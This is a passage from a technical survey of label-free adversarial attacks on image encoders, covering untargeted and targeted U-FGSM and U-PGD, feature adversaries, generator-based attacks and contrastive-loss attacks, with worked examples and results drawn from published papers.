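2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at the small offset r = ξv.
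3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if desired, then return εv.

Step 2 does not require computing the Hessian H explicitly, because the gradient at ξv is approximately ξHv. If the procedure runs for one iteration and takes the sign of the gradient instead of rescaling it, it is U-FGSM with the KL divergence. Miyato and colleagues compared class probabilities, so their method needs a classification head, but Petrov and Kwiatkowska apply the same idea to the output of any encoder.

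Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) found in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that using more than one power iteration during training brought no substantial improvement. They also trained classifiers with random perturbations of the same length, which is equivalent to using no power iterations. Compared with random perturbations, one iteration lowered the test error from 18.6% to 14.9% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, and from 6.8% to 1.4% on handwritten digits with 100 labels.

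The gradient at the offset therefore contains useful information that a random direction lacks. But these are error rates on clean images after training, so they don't show that one step comes close to the largest possible divergence. In the example with W, one step reached 0.05 out of a possible 0.17. Measuring how far an attacker can move a representation takes more steps than producing a helpful training signal.

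The offset shouldn't be too small either, because rounding can erase it. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶ in all their experiments, and their colour images were 32 × 32 pixels. An offset of that length spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding would erase the change to every pixel value in this range. A modest fraction of ε is safer.

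Computing Hv exactly also avoids the offset. Miyato and colleagues mention this option but didn't use it because it was awkward in some libraries of the time. For an encoder and squared Euclidean distance, the equivalent is to compute Jv and then multiply the result by Jᵀ, which current libraries can do without building either matrix.

### An ambiguity in the published U-FGSM formula

Petrov and Kwiatkowska print untargeted U-FGSM as

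x̂ = clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓ d(f(x), f(x + η))))

Both representations in this formula depend on x, and the attack fails if the software differentiates both. For a linear encoder f(x) = Wx, the difference f(x + η) − f(x) is Wη, which doesn't contain x. The Euclidean distance between the representations is therefore the same for every x, so its gradient is zero and the attack returns the clean input. Cosine distance doesn't depend on the difference alone, so its gradient may be nonzero, but it still isn't the gradient the attacker wants.

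For a general encoder and squared Euclidean distance, differentiating both terms gives

2 (J(x + η) − J(x))ᵀ (f(x + η) − f(x))

The attack relies on the part of the Jacobian that the two points share, and the subtraction cancels it. The remainder points in a direction that would make the encoder more sensitive to η, and following it may not move the representation away from f(x).

The problem extends beyond linear encoders. Most of the encoders that Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested use ResNet-50, a convolutional architecture that is piecewise linear after training. Its Jacobian stays constant until an internal unit switches on or off. If η is too small to switch any unit, the gradient is zero. Otherwise, the gradient depends only on the units that switched.

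The attacker must therefore treat one of the two representations as a constant. The pseudocode above fixes f(x) and differentiates through f(x + η), which gives a gradient of roughly 2JᵀJη. Fixing f(x + η) and differentiating through f(x) instead gives roughly −2JᵀJη, which moves the input away from the offset point. In the example with W, the second choice produces (−0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.1, −0.1), and the squared divergence is 0.05 in both cases.

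The ambiguity affects only U-FGSM, because the printed U-PGD formula takes the gradient with respect to the current attacked input, which f(x) doesn't depend on. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured untargeted attacks using U-PGD from a random start, with unsquared Euclidean distance and α = 0.001, so their reported results avoid both the ambiguity and the zero gradient.

### Starting points in published code and algorithms

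*Source code for wibench.attacks.adversarial.adversarial* implements an attack that the Russian research institute ISP RAS adapted from WAVES, a benchmark for image watermarks. The program computes the clean representation once and detaches it, so PyTorch treats it as a constant. It then adds uniform noise between −ε and ε, clips the image and takes 200 sign steps, projecting and clipping after each. Its objective is the mean squared difference between the representations, which gives the same steps as the squared Euclidean distance because it only divides that distance by the number of coordinates.

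The default budget is 2/255, and each step is a twentieth of the budget. An input value can cross the whole ball in 40 steps, so 200 steps leave room for the gradient to change direction. A user who switches off the random start must supply another starting perturbation, or the program stops with an error.

The same file contains a variant that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation in each colour channel, but its starting noise is too large. The program still draws each entry of the noise between −ε and ε, but ε is now a length, 5.12 by default, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. After clipping, about nine values in ten are exactly 0 or 1, so the program computes its first gradient on an image of noise. The projection then shrinks the perturbation to the allowed length, so the mistake wastes little more than one of the 100 steps.

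Pulfer and colleagues' printed algorithm starts the attacked image at the clean image, then lowers the centred cosine similarity between their representations while holding the clean one constant. The gradient of that similarity is zero at the starting point, so in exact arithmetic all 50 steps would return the original image. But one of their attacks lowered the similarity from 1 to −0.8, so the runs must have moved away from the clean image through some step that isn't in the printed algorithm.

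The attack code may add a random offset, or rounding error may make the computed gradient of the cosine similarity tiny instead of exactly zero. A sign step turns even a tiny gradient into a full-size step, so the rounding error would in effect provide a random start. The printed update has no sign function, and multiplying the raw gradient by the step size of 0.0004 would make a rounding error even smaller. However, that step size would suit a sign step, because 50 steps could then move an input value by up to 0.02, or about five levels, and the attacked images differed from the originals by about 2.5 levels on average. Rounding error is still not a dependable way to start an attack, because with squared Euclidean distance the gradient is exactly zero if the encoder returns identical vectors for identical images.

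### Earlier attacks on a classifier's features

Researchers attacked the internal features of classifiers without labels before U-FGSM and U-PGD had names, though not all of these attacks maximised a distance. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017) computed a single perturbation, intended to work on most images, without using any images, so there was no clean representation to move away from. They started from random noise, fed the perturbation alone into the network, and adjusted it to raise the product of the average activations across many layers, aiming to fill the network with meaningless signals. With pixel changes limited to 10 levels, the perturbation changed the predicted class of 81.6% of ImageNet validation images for VGG-F, a small network, but only 43.6% for the deeper VGG-19.

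*FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) computes a separate perturbation for each image. At every layer, it classifies the clean image's activations as strong or weak by comparing them with an average, then uses gradient steps to weaken the strong ones and strengthen the weak ones. The clean image doesn't minimize this objective, so the gradient there is generally nonzero and the attack can start from the image itself.

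Ganeshan and colleagues then measured the cosine distance between clean and attacked features just before the classification layer, after ten attack steps with a budget of eight pixel levels. For ResNet-152, their attack produced an average distance of 0.81, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for three versions of PGD aimed at the classifier's output. For Inception-v3 the gap was much smaller, 0.55 compared with 0.41 to 0.51. Attacking the features can therefore move them farther than attacking the predicted class, though how much farther depends on the network.

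## Targeted attacks that give one input the representation of another

A targeted label-free attack involves two inputs. The attacker alters the source x so that its representation comes close to that of the target x′:

minimise d(f(x + δ), f(x′)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The altered image still looks like the source to a person, but a head that takes only representations as input receives almost the same vector as it would for the target.

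### Targeted U-FGSM and U-PGD

The targeted attacks of Petrov and Kwiatkowska subtract the sign step instead of adding it, because the divergence should now fall:

```
Targeted U-FGSM
Given: encoder f, source x, target x′, divergence d, step size α

1. t ← f(x′)
2. g ← gradient of d(f(z), t) with respect to z, at z = x
3. return clip(x − α · sign(g))
```

```
Targeted U-PGD
Given: encoder f, source x, target x′, divergence d,
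       budget ε, step size α, steps K

1. t ← f(x′)
2. draw each entry of u uniformly between −ε and ε
3. z ← clip(x + u)
4. repeat K times:
       g ← gradient of d(f(z), t) with respect to z
       z ← clip(Π(z − α · sign(g)))
5. return z
```

Targeted U-FGSM needs no offset η. For squared Euclidean distance, the gradient at the clean source is

2 J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − f(x′))

The bracketed term in the gradient is zero at the start of the untargeted attack. Here it starts as the difference between the two images' representations, so the gradient is nonzero unless the representations are equal or the Jacobian cancels the difference. If the Jacobian cancels it, no small change to the input brings the representation closer to the target, to first order. This happens, for example, when an encoder normalises its outputs to length 1 and the target representation is exactly opposite the source, because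 small movements along the sphere of possible representations then leave the distance unchanged to first order. Such an exact alignment is unlikely with real images.

The random start in U-PGD is therefore optional. The targeted U-FGSM formula also lacks the ambiguity of the untargeted one, because the target's representation doesn't depend on x.

### One step with two inputs

For the same linear encoder f(x) = Wx, with W = [[3, 1], [0, 1]] and ε = α = 0.1, suppose the target's representation differs from the source's by (−0.2, 0.5), a distance of 0.539. The gradient at the source is −2Wᵀ(−0.2, 0.5) = (1.2, −0.6). Its signs are (+, −), so subtracting the step gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1). The representation moves by Wδ = (−0.2, 0.1), which leaves a gap of (0, 0.4).

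The distance has fallen from 0.539 to 0.4, and no other perturbation within the budget can reduce it further. The second output equals the second input, so it can rise by at most 0.1, which leaves it at least 0.4 below the target. An exact match would need a budget of 0.5.

Two more targets, both at a distance of 0.3, show how much the direction matters:

| Required shift | Distance before | After one step | Best within the budget |
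|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0.5) | 0.539 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.141 | 0 |
| (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.224 | 0.2 |

This encoder responds strongly to its first input, so the attacker can match the target at (0.3, 0) exactly with δ = (0.1, 0). The attacker cannot reach the target at (0, 0.3), even though it is just as near. A single full-size step misses the best point for both targets. For (0.3, 0), the step changes the second input, which should stay unchanged, and smaller steps would correct this.

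With a linear encoder, the targeted attack is also easier to optimise than the untargeted one. The squared distance to a fixed target is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and U-PGD with small enough steps ends close to the optimum from any starting point. The untargeted attack maximises a convex function and can get stuck at a corner of the allowed perturbation set that is only a local maximum. Deep encoders are not linear, so neither attack is guaranteed to get close to the optimum.

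### The first feature adversaries

Sabour, Cao and colleagues introduced this attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015). They called the target image the "guide" and the altered images "feature adversaries", to distinguish them from "label adversaries", which an attacker optimises to receive a wrong label. They minimised the squared Euclidean distance between the altered image's representation and the guide's, and limited the change to any pixel value, usually to 10 levels out of 255. They used L-BFGS-B rather than sign steps. L-BFGS-B is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the objective's curvature from past gradients and keeps every variable within set bounds.

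Sabour and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, using its FC7 layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers just before the class scores. CaffeNet was trained with labels, but the attack didn't use any. They drew 100 random pairs of source and guide images and attacked each source. CaffeNet never classified the attacked image as the source's class, and in 95% of cases it classified it as the guide's class. On five other networks, the share classified as the guide's class was between 97% and 100%.

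At a budget of five levels, the distance between the attacked representation and the guide's averaged 32% of the original distance between source and guide. It fell to 12% at 10 levels and 5% at 25.

An attacked representation could be close to the guide's and still lie in a region where no natural image has its representation. To check this, Sabour and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of the attacked representation, leaving out the guide, with those of the guide. On CaffeNet, all three were the same in 71% of cases and at least two in 95%. On GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the figures were 87% and 100%. They also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the natural representations around each guide, and the attacked representations fitted it about as well as real neighbours did. A defender who looks for unusual representations may therefore fail to detect these attacks.

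Unlike feature adversaries, label adversaries often lay far from their nearest neighbours, and the local Gaussian fit them poorly. They also kept more of the source's internal activity. Of the FC7 units active in either the source or the attacked image, 39% were active in both for label adversaries and 12% for feature adversaries. In the fifth convolutional layer, the overlap was 70% for label adversaries and 33% for feature adversaries. Matching a representation requires replacing most of what the network computed for the source, while changing a label can require only a push across the nearest decision boundary.

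This also limits what a single step can achieve. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source and optimised the perturbation for that approximation. The result stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide. Targeted U-FGSM relies on the same approximation. Sabour and colleagues also tried a one-step sign attack on FC7, which is in effect targeted U-FGSM with squared Euclidean distance. Its results fitted the Gaussian around the guide less well than those of the full optimisation.

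Untrained networks are also vulnerable, so training is not the only cause of the weakness. The attack at 10 levels reduced the FC7 distance to 12% on average in a copy of CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights, and to 26% with ordinary random weights. For some low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, the attack failed until Sabour and colleagues raised the budget so far that traces of the guide became visible.

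### From L-BFGS to iterated gradient steps

Later versions replaced L-BFGS-B with simpler updates. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) takes repeated gradient steps towards a target representation and stops once the distance falls below a threshold or the network predicts the desired class. LOTS divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry instead of taking its sign, so only the most influential pixel values move by the full step, as *FAME* (2026) notes. *FAME* applies LOTS to face recognition, where the attacker alters one photograph until its representation approaches that of a chosen person in the system's gallery. Neither the attack nor a system that identifies people by comparing representations needs a classification head.

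CleverHans, a software library of adversarial attacks, includes an attack very close to targeted U-PGD. The documentation of its *attacks module* describes the attack as similar to Kurakin and colleagues' iterated FGSM, but applied to internal representations. The user supplies the target representation and the name of a layer. By default the attack takes 10 steps of 0.05 with ε = 0.3, which is about 77 levels out of 255, so anyone attacking photographs would have to lower ε to keep the change inconspicuous.

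Using the same attack implementation matters when comparing results. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) warn in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that high accuracy under attack can come from either a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack.

### Impersonating a class behind a private head

To make a private classifier label a picture of a cat as a dog, the attacker needs only the public encoder, the picture of the cat and a picture of a dog that the classifier recognises.

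Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) point out in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* that an input would be guaranteed to get the target's label if its representation exactly matched the target's at the last layer copied from the public model. An approximate match also suffices if the head gives the same label to every representation at least as close to the target's, but the attacker can't check this without access to the head.

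Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four private classifiers with 1,000 random pairs of source and target images each. They limited the perturbation with DSSIM, a measure of visible structural change, instead of the ℓ∞ norm:

| Private task | Layers kept frozen | Sources labelled as the target's class |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% |
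| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% |

The attack worked well where the private system used the public encoder unchanged, but it barely worked where the owner had retrained every layer. The tasks and budgets also differed, so freezing the encoder may not explain all of the difference in results.

Wang and colleagues also ran a strong supervised attack on each public model's original classification head instead of its representation, but fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled the private classifiers. The private classifiers have different decision boundaries, so a perturbation that barely crosses one of the public head's boundaries may not cross any of theirs.

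### Cats and dogs on nine encoders

Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured impersonation with targeted U-PGD on 25,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. For each encoder, they trained a linear probe on ImageNet and kept only the photographs that it classified correctly. They formed pairs of one cat and one dog and, without using the probe, attacked each image to bring its representation as close as possible to the other's. They averaged two success rates, one for cats impersonating dogs and one for dogs impersonating cats.

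The table gives the rates for encoders without adversarial training. All of them are self-supervised except ResNet-50, which learned from ImageNet's labels:

| Encoder | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 76.5% | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| PixPro | 43.0% | 71.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 23.2% | 71.9% | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| SimCLRv2 | 40.0% | 74.5% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
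| SimSiam | 21.0% | 52.4% | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| MOCO with non-semantic negatives | 48.7% | 75.5% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| MOCOv2 | 34.2% | 62.8% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| MAE | 12.5% | 43.2% | 74.6% | 83.9% |
| MOCOv3 | 21.0% | 52.4% | 82.7% | 90.2% |

After 50 steps, more than three quarters of the attacks succeeded on every encoder. Ranking the encoders after only three steps would have been misleading. MAE had by far the lowest attack success rate after three steps, but MOCOv2 and SimSiam had lower rates than MAE after 50. AMDIM went from one of the lower rates to the highest. Adversarial training roughly halved MOCOv2's rate at three steps but barely lowered it at 50.

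Across encoders, a closer match doesn't always mean more successful impersonation. On a separate set of photographs, 50 steps with ε = 0.05 left a median of 44% of the original distance for AMDIM and 21% for MOCOv2, a ratio that Petrov and Kwiatkowska call the relative quantile. Yet AMDIM had the higher impersonation rate. The different images may explain this, but impersonation may also succeed with a larger remaining distance on some encoders than on others, depending on the heads.

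The rates may be lower for classes less related than cats and dogs, which are fairly similar. The published examples also use a generous budget of ε = 0.10, or about 25 levels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe the perturbations on standard encoders as looking like noise. These perturbations don't look like features of the other animal, so a person would still recognise the cat as a cat.

### Choosing a target

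An attacker who wants a particular class can usually pick from many images of it. Wang and colleagues paired sources and targets at random, which often matched a male actor with a female one, or faces under different lighting. They note that attackers could raise their success rate by choosing a source that resembles the target. If any wrong class will do, the attacker can try several targets and keep the one that leaves the smallest distance between the two representations. Trying five target images per source was enough to make the face and iris classifiers misclassify every source.

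In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) measured how the difficulty of a targeted attack varies with the target class. They ranked ImageNet's 1,000 classes by the probability the network gave each one for the clean image, moved the image's features towards those of a target image, and tested the result on other networks. Their best method produced the target class in 38.0% of cases when the target was the second-ranked class, 21.1% for the tenth, 11.2% for the hundredth and 1.7% for the last. These rates are low partly because the attack had to transfer to networks that weren't used to create it.

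*Headless Horseman* (2020) found the same tendency in a setting closer to a public encoder with a private head. The attack targets a class from the ImageNet head that comes with the public network, while the victim uses a new head trained for CIFAR-10. Targeting classes that were already likely under the public head did more damage than targeting unlikely ones. With 80 steps and ε = 8/255, the attack raised the victim's error from 22.1% to 66.2%, while random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.4%. The attack needs a public head, so it is not strictly label-free, but that head helps the attacker find easy targets.

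The worked example suggests one reason for such differences. The budget lets an attacker move the representation far in directions where the encoder is sensitive but only a little in others, so one target can be much harder to reach than another at the same distance. An attacker can compute the remaining distance for every candidate target and discard those that the attack can't approach.

Feature maps keep a separate vector for each position in the image, and Euclidean distance compares these vectors position by position, so the layout of the picture matters too. If the cat in the source is on the left and the dog in the target is on the right, the attack has to match the dog's position as well as its features. Gao and colleagues point out that an earlier method made this worse by choosing the target image with the largest Euclidean distance from the source. They replaced that distance with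 measures that ignore position, such as the difference between the two images in each channel's mean and variance.

In one test of transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 with random target classes, the earlier method succeeded in 1.8% of cases. Matching means and variances raised this to 4.2%, and a measure that compares all pairs of feature vectors raised it to 6.1%. Unlike an attack on patch tokens, an attack on a single vector that summarises the whole image avoids much of this problem, because the vector has no separate entries for each position.

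### A generator for one threat image

U-PGD has to run a new optimisation for every source. The *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* trains a second network, the generator G, to produce the perturbations instead. The attacker first picks a target, which the paper calls the "threat image", and then trains G on a collection of unlabelled images to minimise

2 · ‖f(x + G(x)) − f(x_t)‖₂ + ‖G(x)‖₂

where x_t is the threat image. The first term pulls every image towards the threat image's representation, and the second keeps the perturbation small. The encoder stays fixed throughout, and after each training step the attacker clips the perturbation to the budget.

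Once the generator G is trained, attacking a new image takes one pass through it and no gradients. For an attacker with many images, this takes much less computation than U-PGD, but training the generator takes time, and a different threat image needs a new generator. U-PGD can also adapt fully to each source image and stop when the match is good enough, while the generator has to work on images it has never seen.

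The experiments used ten encoders, each a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a different method. The attacker trained the generator on one dataset, and the victim trained a classifier on the same dataset or another. The table shows how often that classifier gave the attacked image the same class as the threat image, averaged over the ten encoders:

| Generator's training images | Victim's task: CIFAR-10 | Victim's task: STL-10 | Victim's task: ANIMALS10 |
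|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

The averages don't show how much the rate varied between encoders. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and a victim model used on ANIMALS10, the rate was 98.3% for SupCon, which trains with labels, and 21.2% for MOCOv3. The choice of threat image mattered less. Nine other threat images, tried on SupCon, gave averages between 83.7% and 100% across the three tasks.

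The perturbation has to depend on the source image, because different images have to move in different directions to reach the same representation. When the *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* replaced the generator with a single perturbation shared by all images, average success over seven encoders fell from nearly 100% to 34.9% on CIFAR-10, 76.1% on STL-10 and 9.1% on ANIMALS10.

Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave inconsistent results. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on the MOCOv2 encoder but stayed at 100% on SimCLR. The paper's explanation is that cosine distance ignores the length of the representation. This can't fully explain the results, because on STL-10 the success rate on MOCOv3 was higher with cosine distance (100%) than with Euclidean distance (73.4%).

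The attack also worked after victims fine-tuned their encoders on STL-10, with average success ranging from 84.3% to 100% across six encoders. By contrast, Wang and colleagues recorded 1.1% success against the fully retrained flower classifier. The *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* attributes its result to how little the encoder's parameters changed during fine-tuning, and the parameters of Wang and colleagues' classifier may have changed more.

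These rates are hard to compare with those for U-PGD. The paper doesn't give the ε used in its experiments, but clipping alone must have allowed conspicuous changes, because the attacked images looked different from the originals without the penalty on the perturbation's size. The paper compares its attack with five others but not with targeted U-PGD, so it is unclear whether the generator works as well as a separate optimisation for each image.

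Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested targeted U-PGD on pre-trained encoders in 2022, before the *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, which also claims to be the first targeted attack on such encoders. Wang and colleagues had used the same principle against private classifiers in 2018. The new contribution of the *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* is its generator, which an attacker can train once and then use on any number of sources.

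## Attacks that maximise a training loss instead of a distance

The sign step works for any differentiable function of the input, not just for a distance between two representations. Petrov and Kwiatkowska use this to define loss-based attacks, which include the supervised and label-free attacks as special cases. Developers train self-supervised encoders with a loss that needs no labels, so an attacker can try to maximise this loss.

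### One definition for single inputs and batches

Let ℒ(x̂) be any differentiable loss that the attacker can compute for the altered input x̂. Loss-based FGSM takes one step from the clean input:

x̂ = clip(x + α · sign(∇ℒ(x)))

Loss-based PGD starts from a random point in the ball and repeats

x̂ₖ₊₁ = clip(Π(x̂ₖ + α · sign(∇ℒ(x̂ₖ))))

Targeted attacks use the same formula, but the attacker negates the quantity they want to lower, which reverses the sign of every gradient entry.

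A batch attack alters N inputs at once, and its loss ℒ̄ can depend on all of them. Each input has its own ball and moves along its own part of the gradient:

x̂ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ᵢ ℒ̄(x₁, …, x_N))), where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ

If ℒ̄ is a sum of N separate losses, one per input, the result is the same as that of N single attacks. But if x₁ also appears in the loss for x₂, the step for x₁ takes its effect on x₂ into account. The batch attack is the most general form, and the others follow from a choice of loss:

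| Attack | Loss to maximise | Inputs altered together |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, untargeted | L(h(f(x̂)), y) | 1 |
| Supervised, targeted | −L(h(f(x̂)), t) | 1 |
| U-FGSM and U-PGD, untargeted | d(f(x̂), f(x)), with f(x) constant | 1 |
| U-FGSM and U-PGD, targeted | −d(f(x̂), f(x′)) | 1 |
| Single-input contrastive | contrastive loss of x̂ | 1 |
| Batch contrastive | sum of the contrastive losses in the batch | N |

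Untargeted U-FGSM still needs its small offset η.

### Contrastive loss

SimCLR, a widely used self-supervised method, makes two views of every image in a batch by random cropping, flipping and recolouring. The two views of one image form a positive pair and should have similar representations. The views of all other images in the batch are negatives, and their representations should differ from those of the pair.

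Let z be the representation of one view, v that of the other view of the same image, and n₁, n₂, … those of the negatives, all scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss is

ℒ = −ln [ exp(z·v/T) / (exp(z·v/T) + Σₖ exp(z·nₖ/T)) ]

The dot products are cosine similarities, and the temperature T controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction acts as the probability of picking the right partner for z from all the candidates. The loss is therefore a cross-entropy in which every image is its own class.

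For example, take a single negative, T = 0.5, v = (1, 0, 0) and n = (0, 1, 0). An attacker who controls z can raise the loss in two ways:

| Position of z | Similarity to own view | Similarity to other image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Nearer the other image: (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Farther from its own view: (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.26 |
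| Both: (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.91 |

The last two positions are equally far from v, so an attack that only maximised the distance from v would score them equally. The contrastive loss is more than three times as high at the position near the other image.

The gradient contains both effects. If p is the probability of the right partner and qₖ that of negative k, then, leaving aside the scaling to length 1,

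∇ℒ with respect to z = (1/T) · [Σₖ qₖnₖ − (1 − p)v]

The first term pulls z towards the negatives, as a targeted attack would, and gives the most weight to the nearest ones. The second pushes z away from the other view of the same input, as an untargeted attack does. The attack can usually start at the clean input, because the two views differ and the negatives add their own gradient.

### Which views the attacker moves

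Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, ran PGD on this loss, perturbing one view at a time while keeping the second view and the negatives fixed. The gradient passes through the encoder and its projection head, which outputs 128 numbers. They attack a randomly cropped and recoloured copy instead of the original image, so the same image yields different perturbations during training. Their training method, RoCL, then treats the attacked copy as an extra view that should match the clean ones.

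In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) attack the whole batch with one FGSM step. They interpret the contrastive loss as the loss of a classifier whose weight vector for image k is f(xₖ)/T. Changing one image changes its weight vector, which appears in the loss of every image in the batch, so the attack takes all the other images into account when it perturbs each one.

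Ho and Vasconcelos compute the gradient at a point where the two views of each image are identical. If the representations have length 1, the similarity within each pair is then at its maximum and contributes no gradient. The single step therefore depends only on the negatives, so to first order the attack moves images towards each other rather than away from their own views.

These perturbations lowered the accuracy of a downstream classifier by only 20%, much less than supervised attacks usually do. Ho and Vasconcelos attribute this to the changing batches. In their account, the images in each batch take the place of a classifier's stable weights, which makes the direction of the attack uncertain. Using a single step and a loss without class boundaries may also have weakened the attack. They wanted to improve representations rather than robustness. Adding the attacked images to SimCLR's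 training raised linear accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 53.8% to 55.5%, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, compared attacks on one view with attacks on both. When both views can move, they can move in opposite directions, which roughly doubles the gap that a given budget allows as long as the encoder is close to linear. The method, ACL, has three variants. The first trains on pairs with both views attacked, the second on pairs with one attacked view, and the "dual stream" variant on a clean pair and a fully attacked pair together. After pre-training, they trained each network further on attacked CIFAR-10 images with labels:

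| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Both views attacked | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| One view attacked | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| Dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Training with the stronger attack alone did not work better than training with the weaker one. Attacking both views barely improved robustness over plain SimCLR and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Jiang and colleagues think that requiring agreement only between worst-case pairs degrades the features.

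Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, add the image's high-frequency component to the loss as another view. This component keeps edges and fine texture and drops smooth changes in brightness and colour. The loss compares the attacked image, two ordinary views and the high-frequency view in pairs. Only pairs that include the attacked image affect the attack's gradient, so the attack pushes the representation away from three reference points instead of one. The attack loss can be computed without labels, but the full method, AdvCL, also trains with pseudo-labels from a network trained on ImageNet's labels.

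### An attack that keeps the training loss low

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Examples Can Be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, use the training loss in the opposite way. They look for an input that is as different as possible from the original but has no higher loss:

minimise I(x, x + δ) subject to ℒ(x + δ) ≤ ℒ(x)

I is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Estimating it takes many samples, and a single image is only one, so Hsu and colleagues pass both images through the model's first convolutional layer, treat the feature maps as samples, and train a small network to estimate I from them. The search takes 40 gradient steps by default. Each step lowers I and, if the loss is above its limit, also lowers the loss, with a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it runs. The steps use the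 full gradient, not just its sign.

For an autoencoder, the constraint requires the output for the altered image to be at least as close to the original image as the output for the original was. Hsu and colleagues recommend dropping the limit ε, so the altered image may look quite different. Unlike the other attacks, theirs exposes the model's failure to tell different inputs apart. U-PGD, for example, finds inputs that look the same but that the model separates.

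The search met the loss constraint for every CIFAR-10 training image under SimCLR. Retraining with the altered images raised linear accuracy by 1.58 percentage points from 91.30%. Hsu and colleagues compare this with the 0.05-point gain that Ho and Vasconcelos reported, but that gain was over a much weaker SimCLR model, with 83.27% accuracy, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better.

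### Weak attacks without negatives

Some self-supervised methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, use only positive pairs. They train the network to minimise the cosine distance between two views of an image. Techniques such as blocking the gradient through one view keep the network from giving every image the same vector. An attack that maximises this loss is almost the same as untargeted U-PGD with cosine distance, except that the reference point is a second view instead of the clean input.

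Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* that maximising the training loss produces poor attacks. Moving the representation in any direction away from the other view raises the loss, so the attack may push it to an arbitrary place that no other class occupies. Training on such examples teaches the encoder little about the boundaries between classes. They see a milder version of the problem in contrastive methods, where the loss treats all pairs alike, regardless of how useful each one is to the attack.

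TARO addresses this by giving each image a target from the same batch and raising the similarity to it. This is targeted U-PGD with cosine distance, measured after the extra layers that SimSiam and BYOL use in training. TARO picks the target with the highest sum of two scores. One is the cosine similarity between the two images' representations. The other is the entropy of the candidate's output when read as class scores, which is high for images that are ambiguous to the network. (The printed entropy formula lacks its minus sign, so copying it literally would favour unambiguous images.) For contrastive methods, TARO removes the positive pair from the attack loss and adds the similarity to the target.

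Kim, Ha and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with each kind of attack, fitted linear probes on clean images, and then attacked the resulting classifiers with ε = 8/255. They used 20 steps of PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

| Method | Negatives | PGD: loss-based training | PGD: targeted training | AutoAttack: loss-based training | AutoAttack: targeted training |
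|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | no | 16.2% | 31.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| SimSiam | no | 32.3% | 44.7% | 24.4% | 36.4% |
| RoCL | yes | 42.9% | 45.4% | 27.2% | 28.0% |
| ACL | yes | 39.4% | 39.7% | 36.0% | 35.8% |

The targeted attack improved the two methods without negatives by 12 to 22 points. It helped RoCL slightly and left ACL almost unchanged, as expected if the negatives already supply targets. On CIFAR-100, SimSiam's accuracy under PGD rose from 13.3% to 22.2%, and RoCL's from 17.2% to 18.9%. But the BYOL baseline may be unusually weak. Kim, Ha and colleagues had to reimplement an earlier adversarial version of BYOL. The original work reported 37.9% for that version with a larger network.

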